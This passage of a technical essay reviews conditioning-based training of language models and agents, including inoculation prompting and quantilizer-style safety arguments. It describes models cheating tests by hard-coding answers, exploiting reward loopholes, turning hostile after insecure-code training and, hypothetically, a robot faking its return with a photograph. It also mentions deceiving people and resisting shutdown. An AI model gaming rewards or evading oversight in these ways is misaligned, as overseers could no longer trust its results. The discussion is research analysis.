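2. The program sorts all completions so far into five equal groups by score. Each group has its own special token.
3. The model trains to predict each completion, given the prompt and the token for its group, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the original model.
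4. The model generates new completions with the token for the best group, and the cycle repeats.

This resembles the Online Decision Transformer, but each completion gets a single reward at the end, so there is no return-to-go to update. With the groups, the operator also doesn't have to guess an achievable score, because they always ask for the best fifth.

Lu and colleagues used Quark to make GPT-2 less toxic, with a commercial toxicity classifier as the reward. They generated 25 completions for each of 10,000 test prompts. *Perplexity*, in the last column, measures how improbable the text is according to a larger language model, and lower values suggest more fluent text.

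| Model | Average of the worst toxicity score per prompt | Prompts with at least one toxic completion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 |

Quark scored better than PPO without a value network. However, the same classifier supplied both the reward and the test scores, and human raters judged Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 12% of pairs and more toxic in 12%. The raters did find Quark's text more fluent and relevant.

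The poor samples were useful. In a separate comparison, training only on the best group lowered the share of prompts with a toxic completion from 3.5% to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the text became much more repetitive. Lu and colleagues suspect overfitting to a small set of samples. As training went on, completions became less toxic under every token, including the one for the worst group. The Online Decision Transformer's label also lost much of its range during online training.

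### Labels during pretraining

Quark starts from a model that has already learned to produce toxic text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applies the labels from the start of pretraining. Each sentence in the training data, or each line of code, gets a "good" or "bad" token in front of it, based on an automatic score. The model learns from all the text, and at run time the operator starts it with the "good" token. Korbak and colleagues compare this method, *conditional training*, to the Decision Transformer.

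Each model had 124 million parameters and was trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Separate models learned to avoid toxic language, personal information such as email addresses, and violations of a Python style guide. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. General ability on the two text tasks stayed about the same.

Filtering out low-scoring documents was the strongest alternative. It produced the fewest style violations in code, but on code and personal information it moved the model further from GPT-3, a much larger model that was the team's reference for general ability. Filtering did better than conditional training on HumanEval, a test of writing working programs, where conditional training did worse than ordinary pretraining. Two methods that give high-scoring text more weight in the loss improved little on ordinary pretraining,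 so the result depends on more than having access to the scores.

Introducing feedback early in training also helped. On personal information, where lower scores are better, conditional training throughout pretraining gave a score of 0.0013. Introducing feedback only for the last half of training gave 0.0018 at best, and only for the last tenth gave 0.0023. Models trained with labels throughout also needed ten rounds of searching for harmful prompts before they scored as badly as a late-trained model did after one. Their scores still got worse with every round, so the label reduced the bad behaviour but prompts could still elicit it.

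These experiments are weak evidence against RLHF, because the team left out its runs of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which did worse than supervised fine-tuning. The models were also very small by current standards. But Google used the method in a large commercial model, PaLM 2 (2023), adding control tokens to a fraction of the pretraining data, with good results on toxicity. Scoring the data takes little compute compared with pretraining, since the scorer can be much smaller than the model.

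### Feedback in words

A token for "good" contains very little information. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) puts two answers to the same question into one training sequence, the worse one with a label such as "Bad" and the better one with "Good". The model can then use the contrast when it predicts the better answer. The loss covers only the answers, so the model doesn't learn to write the labels. Because the two answers are often similar, the method also hides up to 5% of the earlier tokens during training to discourage copying. At run time, "Good" is added to the user's question.

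The Chain of Hindsight paper fine-tuned models such as the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and asked 75 people to compare summaries. Raters preferred Chain of Hindsight to RLHF in 45% of comparisons and RLHF in 31%, averaged over accuracy, coherence and coverage, and the rest were ties. They also preferred it to plain conditional fine-tuning, which uses one label and one answer, by 42% to 30%. Training on contrasting answers therefore seems to help beyond the label alone, though the team ran all the baselines themselves and RLHF is sensitive to its settings.

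Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, replace the fixed labels with written feedback. Their *feedback-conditional policy* trains on triples of a question, an answer and a comment such as "correct but verbose", with the comment placed before the question. At run time, the model is given a favourable comment in the same position. Luo and colleagues show that the ideal policy is the optimum of KL-penalised training with the comment's log-probability as the reward, which is the graded case above.

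A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained in two stages. The first stage used one correct and one incorrect answer per question, with comments from GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model. In the second, the Qwen model generated answers conditioned on favourable comments, received new comments on those answers, and was trained on both. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics and three general reasoning benchmarks.

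| Method | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Filtered imitation of correct answers | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Feedback-conditional, first stage | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO from the base model | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Filtered imitation, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Feedback-conditional, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

With recorded answers alone, comments did slightly worse than filtering. Nearly all the improvement in mathematics came from collecting new answers, as it did for the Online Decision Transformer on some tasks. The final scores are level with GRPO's, but GRPO was at a disadvantage because it trained on GPT-5-nano's numerical scores, even though a program can usually check mathematics answers directly. The result also depends on settings, and the team's default configuration reached only 35.3 in mathematics.

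The model learned the comments unevenly. On one mathematics benchmark, it got 68.5% right with a favourable comment and 17.1% with a damning one, so it clearly distinguished good work from bad. With a comment that mentioned superfluous code, 74% of answers contained code, but so did 56% with the damning comment, which didn't mention code, compared with 23% with the favourable one. Comments that praised brevity caused a worse problem in the second stage. Short answers were praised for being short, and training on them made the next answers shorter still, until their length eventually collapsed and the team had to remove such comments. A loop that conditions on feedback can therefore drift towards whatever the feedback rewards, much as reward training can.

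Neither Quark nor Chain of Hindsight displaced training on numerical rewards, which was still the standard for both alignment and reasoning when Luo and colleagues wrote. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes feedback-conditioned training among current research methods and notes that it keeps more of the feedback than a single number does. The survey also warns that models trained this way may learn to follow any criticism, even when it is wrong.

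### Labels that describe the judge

If feedback is unreliable, a label can record how unreliable it is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) label each training example with a description of its judge, then condition the deployed model on a description of a better judge than any in training.

One experiment used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to say whether a user's sum was correct. The model received 1 point for rejecting a wrong sum and s points for agreeing with it, where s varied from 0.5 to 1.5 and was stated in the prompt. When the prompt set s to 0 at run time, the model agreed with wrong sums 21.6% of the time on average across nine training runs, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without s in the prompt. The model learned to use the stated value in six of the nine runs and did not in the other three. Setting s to 0 was also a modest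 extrapolation, because training already included values of s below 1, which gave fewer points for agreeing with a wrong sum than for rejecting it.

In the other experiment, the team fine-tuned a model on partisan political writing with a label for each slant, then asked for unbiased writing. The label raised the model's even-handedness score from 49.8% to 64.8%. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the label recovered just under half of the drop caused by the biased data. The experiments suggest that a model can sometimes follow a label beyond the range in its data, but not that it does so reliably.

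### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* uses a label to ask for bad behaviour during training and leaves it out at deployment, whereas the methods so far use a label to ask for good behaviour. Two groups published it under that name in October 2025. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a dataset in which every answer to a mathematics question is in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally learns both habits from this data. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals.

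The same method works on more serious side effects. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it hostile to people in unrelated conversations (*emergent misalignment*). Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, and the hostility almost disappeared when they tested the model without that instruction. The model still wrote insecure code, possibly because the instruction described general malice and not the coding habit.

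Their explanation is that the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. If the base model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01, the loss is −ln 0.01 = 4.6. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1, which leaves the model little to learn about answering in Spanish. Instructions that didn't describe the behaviour had little effect, even when their wording was similar.

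In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the method on models that learn to cheat. They trained a Qwen model on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts asked for code that works only on that test, the resulting model wrote more correct programs and cheated less. Across four other cases, instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour before training also tended to be better at preventing it afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The Qwen result doesn't fit easily with the explanation based on surprise, because the instructions worked even though none of them made the model cheat before training. The method can also be sensitive to small changes in wording. In a test of flattery, one instruction told the model to treat the user's solution as correct, and changing its first word from "Behave" to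 "Respond" made it much less effective.

These experiments trained on simple recorded examples. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* used more realistic recorded examples of cheating, and none of the tested instructions clearly reduced misalignment. Results vary in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own examples. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two Qwen models with an instruction that pointed to a loophole. They exploited it nearly 100% of the time with the instruction and almost never without it. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites another 2026 study in which inoculation gave only partial protection against cheating during reinforcement learning.

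A model that has learned a behaviour under one condition still has it, and other prompts may trigger it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculated GPT-4.1 models became misaligned under several system prompts that had no such effect on the original model. The simplest way to restore the behaviour is to type the training instruction. Africa and Holmes therefore use a new token that users can't type. They first train only the token's vectors to stand for the bad behaviour, then fine-tune the model with the token in place of the instruction, and delete the token before deployment. On a Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice, typing the English instruction produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after a version of inoculation that used an English label, and 0.1% of the time after the new method.

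The method failed on flattery and harassment. An attacker with access to the weights could also recover much of the reckless behaviour in two of the three models by searching for unusual prompts. Africa and Holmes conclude that the token hides the behaviour without deleting it.

Developers nevertheless use inoculation. Anthropic used it in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training, and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview in case undetected cheating led to wider misbehaviour. In both cases it modified training on reward rather than replacing it. The reward still determined which behaviour the model learned, and the prompt limited the situations in which that behaviour would later appear.

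## The argument that selecting policies will replace optimising them

A more ambitious proposal than changing the prompts during reward training is to stop training on reward. In *Just Ask for Generalization*, Jang (2021) asked whether a network could learn all the policies in a large dataset by supervised learning, so that an operator could "just ask nicely" for the best one. His main example was the Decision Transformer, published a few months earlier. Jang recommends choosing a training method that can fit huge datasets, training on many related tasks instead of only the one wanted, and labelling the data so that the network can generalise to requests it has never seen. He thinks ordinary language is a good choice for the labels, because it can describe a task or a style as well as a level of skill.

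In 2022, other writers extended the argument to GPT-3 and Gato. They argued that a model has to predict people who pursue goals in order to predict human text well, so a prompt can make it act like an agent pursuing a goal that nobody trained it to pursue. Some also expected larger models to respond better to requests for high performance, including performance above anything in the data.

These arguments support two forecasts. The narrow forecast is that return-conditioned training will become a standard way to build agents. The broad forecast is that most capable behaviour will come from a pretrained distribution with little optimisation for reward, however that behaviour is requested. Both go further than Jang's original post, which presented the idea as an engineering principle and gave no dates.

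The argument has three premises: prediction makes better use of large, varied data than reward optimisation does, the desired policy lies in or near the pretrained distribution, and selection at run time can produce that policy reliably and with little compute.

### Does prediction absorb data better?

Jang compares reinforcement learning with copying an ideal expert who can name the best action in any situation. If a policy chooses the right action 1% of the time, the expert's label supplies that action at once, while trial and error finds it about once in 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning also has to average over the situations in which episodes start and the actions that the policy happens to sample. By Jang's estimate, which the post itself calls "hand-wavy", it needs more episodes by a factor of roughly

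H(s₀) × H(a)

where H(s₀) is the entropy of the starting situations and H(a) is the entropy of the actions. Both are large for a general-purpose robot. Even measuring the success rate on a single task to within 2 percentage points can take about 2,400 trials, and such a robot might face millions of tasks. The team that trained an agent for the video game Dota 2 needed millions of examples in each update to reduce the noise.

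Offline value learning avoids new trials, but Jang expected bootstrapping to become less stable as networks and tasks grew. Colleagues who had tried CQL on large robotics datasets found it harder to get working than plain behaviour cloning. Scaled Q-learning's Atari results later showed that value learning can scale better than this suggests.

The comparison with an ideal expert favours supervised learning too much, because a Decision Transformer has no such expert to imitate. Its data contain whatever actions the recorded policies took, and someone still has to find the good behaviour before a label can select it. In one of Jang's own examples, the developers of AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, found that imitating all human players with labels for skill and strategy worked better than imitating only expert play. But they then used reinforcement learning to reach the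 top level of human play.

Pretraining has since weakened the argument about noise, because the better a starting point prediction provides, the less compute it takes to optimise for reward afterwards. A language model with random weights would almost never write a correct proof, so it would have almost no rewards to learn from. A pretrained model that solves a problem on 10% of its attempts will succeed at least once in eight attempts 57% of the time, which gives training a correct answer to reinforce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used only 1,024 sampled answers per update, and their training still more than doubled a model's accuracy on difficult mathematics problems.

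### Does the base model already contain the solutions?

Yue and colleagues tested the second premise on *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program scores each answer by comparing it with a known solution or by running tests on code. They gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem before and after this training. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

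1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In practice p is unknown. The team therefore sampled n answers, counted the c correct ones, and calculated how often a random choice of k answers would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of ten answers is correct and k is 5, the result is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5.

One experiment trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, then tested it on 821 others and on MATH500, an easier set. The second column is the number of updates multiplied by 1,024.

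| Updates | Answers sampled in training | Olympiad, 1 attempt | Olympiad, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 154,000 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 307,000 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 461,000 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training nearly tripled the single-attempt success rate on the olympiad problems. But the share solved within 256 attempts fell by 5.2 percentage points, or about 43 problems.

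Two invented problems show how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of them on 1% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 1%, and its pass@256 is 92%. Training then raises the success rate on one problem to 60% and lowers it on the other to 0. Pass@1 rises to 30%, but pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found similar crossovers with Llama and with Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters, and on coding and visual problems. However, the starting models in the coding and visual tests already had instruction tuning or had learned from a stronger reasoning model, so those comparisons are weaker evidence of what pretraining alone provides.

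They also examined which problems each model could solve. On the 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for US school students, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On a list of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model did not.

The paper says that base models consistently overtake trained ones as the number of attempts (k) grows, but its results are less uniform. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models slightly beat the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts, and three of the six did so on the olympiad test. The results more consistently show that reward training improves success on the first attempt far more than it widens the range of problems a model can solve.

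### How to read pass@k

Some of the successes may be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME it had one for 5 of 6, after the team excluded an unclear case. The coding results are a further check, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

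A base model's failure to solve a problem is also hard to interpret. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 256 attempts will miss the solution about 97% of the time. Training that raised this rate to 50% would appear to create a new ability, although the base model could already produce the solution. But almost every text has some probability under a language model, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. It is therefore more useful to compare what each model can do within a realistic number of attempts.

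They offer a second kind of evidence that the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model's distribution. They tested only two AIME problems, and found that the base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers was as low as on its own more typical answers. But perplexity averages over all the tokens, so a low value doesn't show that sampling would find the correct solution. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens and the base model gives 40 of them half the probability that it gives its own usual choices. Perplexity rises by less than 3%, but the probability of that exact answer falls by a factor of 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. The correct solution need not be that unlikely, because the model could word it in many other ways.

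Even when a correct answer is among the samples, it still has to be identified. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model 16 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem. At least one answer was correct for 36.7% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 16.7%. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 40.0% and 26.7%. Sampling many answers from the base model is therefore useful mainly where a program can check them, and a developer can also use that program to provide the reward for reinforcement learning.

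As with best-of-n sampling, the computation also has to be repeated for every new question. Making 256 attempts at each of the 821 olympiad test problems means sampling about 210,000 answers, more than the 154,000 sampled in the first 150 training updates. However, a trained model's single attempt solves far fewer problems than 256 checked attempts do.

### Can reward training add abilities?

Reward training struggles with problems that the model never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these problems most need new reasoning but provide no signal to learn it from. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training tasks, can take a model beyond its base model's limits.

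*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that reward training can improve the individual steps on problems the model can already solve, and that the model can then combine these steps into longer solutions that the base model did not produce. For example, suppose a problem takes eight steps and a base model gets each one right 30% of the time. The model solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁸, or about 0.007%, so 256 attempts would include a correct solution less than 2% of the time. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, a single attempt succeeds 43% of the time.

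Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. The base model gave the full solution a probability above zero, so an operator who drew enough samples could have selected it. But with a normal amount of compute, only the trained model can solve the problem. That difference matters more here because the broad forecast is about practical use.

Experimental results differ on how often it happens. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* cites several studies in which training substantially improved pass@k and others in which pass@k fell. Zhang and colleagues also cite *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. In Yue and colleagues' run, by contrast, going from 150 to 450 updates steadily reduced coverage. Generating 32 answers per problem instead of 8 helped slightly, and a small KL penalty made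 coverage worse. So the result doesn't depend only on the number of updates, and the choice of problems and the amount of exploration probably matter too.

*Distillation*, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, more clearly expanded the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The distilled version solved more problems at every number of attempts they tested. This supports Jang's view that models can acquire capable behaviour through supervised learning. But DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to produce the behaviour that the distilled model imitated, just as DeepMind had used it to train most of the agents that Gato imitated.

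### Getting better answers without training

The third premise would be much stronger if a program could find a base model's good answers without a checker. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, try to do this by sampling from the *power distribution*

P(x) ∝ p(x)^α

where p(x) is the base model's probability for a whole answer x. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. By the formula for KL-penalised training, this is also the best possible result of training with an answer's own log probability as the reward and β = 1/3.

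A low temperature also favours likely text, but it sharpens the probabilities one token at a time, so the two methods can favour different answers. Suppose an answer starts with A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A there are three equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.2. After B there is only one, so that answer has a probability of 0.4. If we raise the first token's probabilities to the fourth power, the answer starts with A 84% of the time. Power sampling instead raises the complete answers' probabilities to the fourth power. This gives A a total weight of 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0048 and B a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256, so the answer starts with B 84% of the time. Power sampling can therefore avoid a likely opening whose probability is spread over many continuations.

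These weights can't be calculated for every possible answer, so Karan and Du use a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. It repeatedly regenerates part of a draft, then decides at random whether to keep the new version, favouring versions with a higher probability. They report that single answers produced this way were about as accurate as those from a leading reinforcement learning algorithm, and sometimes more accurate. The method uses no training or external signal, so it could also apply to questions whose answers no program can check.

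It takes a lot of computation, though. With the settings that Zhang and colleagues took from the original paper, a program builds the answer in 16 blocks and makes 10 revisions after each. If a revision regenerates half of the text so far on average, the program generates more than 40 times as many tokens as the final answer contains. Later versions are faster. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the revisions where the next token is uncertain and reports speeds up to 12.6 times higher. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many candidates in parallel, weights them to match the power distribution, and is 7 to 40 times faster than the original with comparable accuracy. Its results also keep improving with extra samples after those of models trained with reinforcement learning have stopped improving.

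Zhang and colleagues tested the original method on newer models and harder problems. They limited every answer to 8,192 tokens. The table gives the accuracy of a single answer, and "greedy" means always choosing the most likely token.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Greedy | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
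| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 76.0% | 74.6% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 20.8% | 23.3% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Power sampling recovered about a fifth of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH500. On AIME it did no better overall than greedy decoding, which takes a fraction of the compute. The share of AIME answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favours probable text may also favour repetition.

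The paper tested only one value of α, and other settings or longer answers might work better. But the results show that the original finding doesn't carry over reliably to hard problems. High probability can be a useful sign of a correct answer when a model usually reasons well, but it is a poor guide when most of the model's attempts fail.

### The choices that reward training changes

Zhang and colleagues then measured how far the trained model's behaviour is from the base model's. They ran both versions of Qwen3-4B side by side on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. At each step, they sampled from the base model unless the two models' most likely next tokens differed, in which case they used the trained model's choice. They also tried simpler changes that don't need the trained model at run time.

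| How the answer was generated | 1 attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice where they differed | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The program used the trained model's choice for about 4% of tokens and the base model's for the rest, which recovered 90.5% of the improvement on a single attempt. Measured by tokens, the wanted policy is therefore very close to the pretrained distribution, as the second premise requires.

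Part of the gain from reinforcement learning is also easy to select. The trained model nearly always opens with "Alright", and making the base model start with that word recovered 35% of the gain. This is elicitation at its simplest, since it adds one token and changes no weights. But the researchers learned which word to use from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Small changes to the opening also mattered, and starting with "Alright, I" scored only 11.6%.

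The rest of the gain was much harder to reach. A typical combined answer had about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 choices. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the changes were ordinary rewording. Very few were words such as "Wait", which often introduce a check of earlier work. Inserting "Wait" by rule did harm, probably because it interrupted reasoning that was going well. When the program used the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement, after the same "Alright" opening, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the trained model's particular choice of tokens rather than from reducing randomness at those points.

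The same experiment suggests that first attempts can improve without reducing coverage. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4% and the combination 67.5%. The combination's lead over the trained model is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over the base model is less certain. An 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. Reward training had produced useful preferences, which worked even better when the program kept some of the base model's variety.

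The combination isn't a substitute for training, because it needs the trained model at every step and takes more compute than running that model alone. To replace reinforcement learning, a selection method would have to find the right choices without the trained model. Zhang and colleagues found that the base model's confidence is a good predictor of where the two models will differ, but choosing the right token at those points remains the difficult part.

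### The forecasts and practice since 2024

Developers moved towards more reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it as central to the reasoning systems of 2024 to 2026, including OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. o1 was among the first large-scale uses of reinforcement learning for reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 was the first model with downloadable weights to match or surpass it. DeepSeek also showed that reinforcement learning could start from a base model without supervised fine-tuning first.

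Jang's argument about the resources that reward optimisation requires helps explain why this happened in mathematics and programming first. A robot has to carry out each attempt in the world or a simulator, and measuring success across many tasks is slow. A language model can generate thousands of solutions in parallel, and a program can check them easily, with no need to collect people's preferences. Together with starting from a pretrained model, this removed much of the burden that had made reward optimisation look impractical.

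The narrow forecast was wrong about language models. Return labels and similar labels have been useful, as with the control tokens in PaLM 2, and conditioning on written feedback matched GRPO in one small comparison. But neither became the standard way to train reasoning. The forecast fits robotics better, because RECAP improves robots by conditioning on an advantage label. However, RECAP depends on a learned value function, and its developer also uses online reinforcement learning.

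The broad forecast has been more accurate. Reinforcement learning for language models starts from a pretrained model, and in the experiments above, much of its effect was to make the model far more reliable at producing solutions it already produced occasionally. Yue and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model both makes this learning possible and limits it, because answers far from its usual output are mostly nonsense and earn no reward. On that account, most of the final policy comes from pretraining.

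The forecast is wrong about "little optimisation". In the small models tested here, 150 updates more than doubled accuracy on olympiad problems, while prompts and sampling methods that didn't rely on a trained model recovered only part of such gains. Larger models and longer training could make optimisation either more or less important. A stronger base model may need less correction, but in longer tasks a small improvement at each step compounds over more steps, as in the eight-step example.

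Jang also allowed for some optimisation. When a reader asked whether learning could completely replace search, Jang agreed in the post that a little search can help a great deal, and recommended relying more on learning when search becomes too hard. Pretraining followed by reinforcement learning fits that advice fairly well, because prediction first narrows the search to plausible answers. But Jang also hoped that once a model had learned all the policies, asking for the best one would be enough, and that has not worked out.

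## Safety claims made for agents built by conditioning

Some researchers prefer conditioning to training on reward because they think it produces safer agents, although it has not replaced reward training for getting the most capable behaviour. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks compares the two methods to two ways of making a picture of a cat. If a program adjusts an image until a classifier is as sure as possible that it shows a cat, the result is a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. An image generator given the caption "cat" produces an ordinary cat, because it samples from pictures like those in its training data. Marks hopes that an agent conditioned on a high reward would likewise earn it by ordinary means, whereas a reward-trained agent might find a strange and harmful way. Marks presents these arguments as sketches that are worth testing with experiments.

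### What an agent gains from imitating people

A model that learns from recordings takes no actions during training, so it doesn't have to knock over vases to learn that they break. CQL and every other offline method share this advantage, which applies only during training. As a commenter on Marks's post pointed out, people keep away from vases, so a deployed robot that drifts close to one has few recordings to imitate.

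Human recordings can also reflect values that the reward leaves out. If the people in the recordings never broke a vase, a model that imitates them is unlikely to break one, even if the reward counts only cleaning speed. Conditioning on a high reward can weaken this protection. If a vase breaks in 1% of all recorded episodes but in 10% of the fastest ones, a model conditioned on the fastest result breaks it 10% of the time. The argument also requires human data, but the D4RL locomotion and Atari recordings come mostly from other reinforcement learning agents.

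Marks also expects a conditioned model to do fewer new things. That rules out some improvements, but it also makes the model less likely to discover how to cheat its reward, deceive people or resist being turned off. This benefit depends on the model behaving predictably in unfamiliar situations. Marks takes some comfort from image generators that still produce normal-looking pictures when given gibberish, but concedes that a harmful policy may differ only slightly from a good one. The approach also needs people who can demonstrate the task safely, whereas training on human feedback only needs people who can judge the results. People can safely demonstrate how to run a kitchen, but perhaps not how to manage a power grid.

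### Satisficers, quantilizers and optimisers

A conditioned agent's safety depends heavily on what the operator requests. Suppose a kitchen robot's return is the number of clean plates a camera counts. Without cheating, returns range from 0 to 10, and 5% of all episodes have a return of 9 or more. In one recorded episode in 100,000, someone held a photograph of 100 plates up to the camera and got a return of 100. The table shows how often a perfect model would copy that trick under the three kinds of request Marks discusses.

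| Request | What the agent resembles | Chance of the trick |
|---|---|---|
| None | the people in the recordings | 0.001% |
| A fixed return of 9 | a *satisficer*, which aims for a result that is good enough | 0 |
| The top 5% of recorded returns | a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the best few per cent of ordinary behaviour | 0.02% |
| Returns weighted by exp(R/5) | something close to an optimiser | at least 99.8% |

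Conditioning on the top 5% can make any behaviour at most 1/0.05 = 20 times as common as it was in the data. Exponential weighting has no such limit. In this example, it multiplies the probability of the trick by exp(20), about 485 million, and that of an honest episode by at most exp(2), about 7. Marks prefers the quantilizer and is nervous about exponential weighting, which the Multi-Game Decision Transformer uses.

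The quantilizer's limit applies to whole episodes. If a program instead picks from the top tenth of actions at each of ten steps, a sequence can become up to 10¹⁰ times as common as it was in the data. Every action may look ordinary in a plan that no person would carry out.

Asking for a fixed reward can also favour cheating. A photograph of exactly nine plates would earn 9 every time, while honest washing rarely does, so asking for 9 favours the photograph over honest washing. But if 4% of the recorded episodes earn 9, the trick can become at most 25 times as common as it was in the full set of recordings.

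### How online training erodes the advantages

A model that only imitates people can't do much better than the best of them. Marks therefore considers the Online Decision Transformer, which also trains on its own episodes. Over time, breaking vases or cheating the reward could become both common and high-scoring in its data.

Marks expects such a change to start slowly. Suppose the data are the last 10,000 episodes, the operator asks for a reward in the top 5%, and the agent has just cheated once by accident. That episode is one of the 500 that match the request, so an accurate model would repeat it only 0.2% of the time. A commenter objected that a capable model can learn a new strategy from a single example, and that one extreme reward could change its expectations about all rewards. Marks replied that the network learns to imitate past episodes that earned the requested reward, even if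 there is a better way to earn it, and that a program sets the target reward from the stored returns.

If the model is accurate, Marks is right about the first few episodes, but the change would then speed up because each new cheating episode makes the next one more likely. With retraining after every episode, the expected number of cheating episodes doubles about every 350 episodes, and cheating would fill the top 5% after about 3,100. People would have until then to notice the cheating and give it a low reward, as Marks hopes they would.

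Marks also suggests keeping half of the training data human-generated. That wouldn't help in this example, because the other 5,000 episodes are enough to fill the top 500 places. Asking for a lower return may also stop working, because online training can leave the return label with little effect, as it did on Hopper.

### The model and the agent it simulates

Another argument is that a predictive model is distinct from the characters it produces. A language model can write the words of both a smuggler and a pursuing police officer, then stop writing both when the scene changes. Supporters compare the model to the laws of physics, which govern everyone's behaviour without sharing anyone's goals. They say that the goals belong to the simulated agent, and that a different prompt produces a different agent.

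They also argue that pretraining gives the model no incentive to influence the world. During pretraining, a program compares the model's predictions with text that already exists. The program never acts on those predictions, so the model can't lower its loss by changing what happens next. Reward training, by contrast, carries out the model's choices and reinforces those with good consequences.

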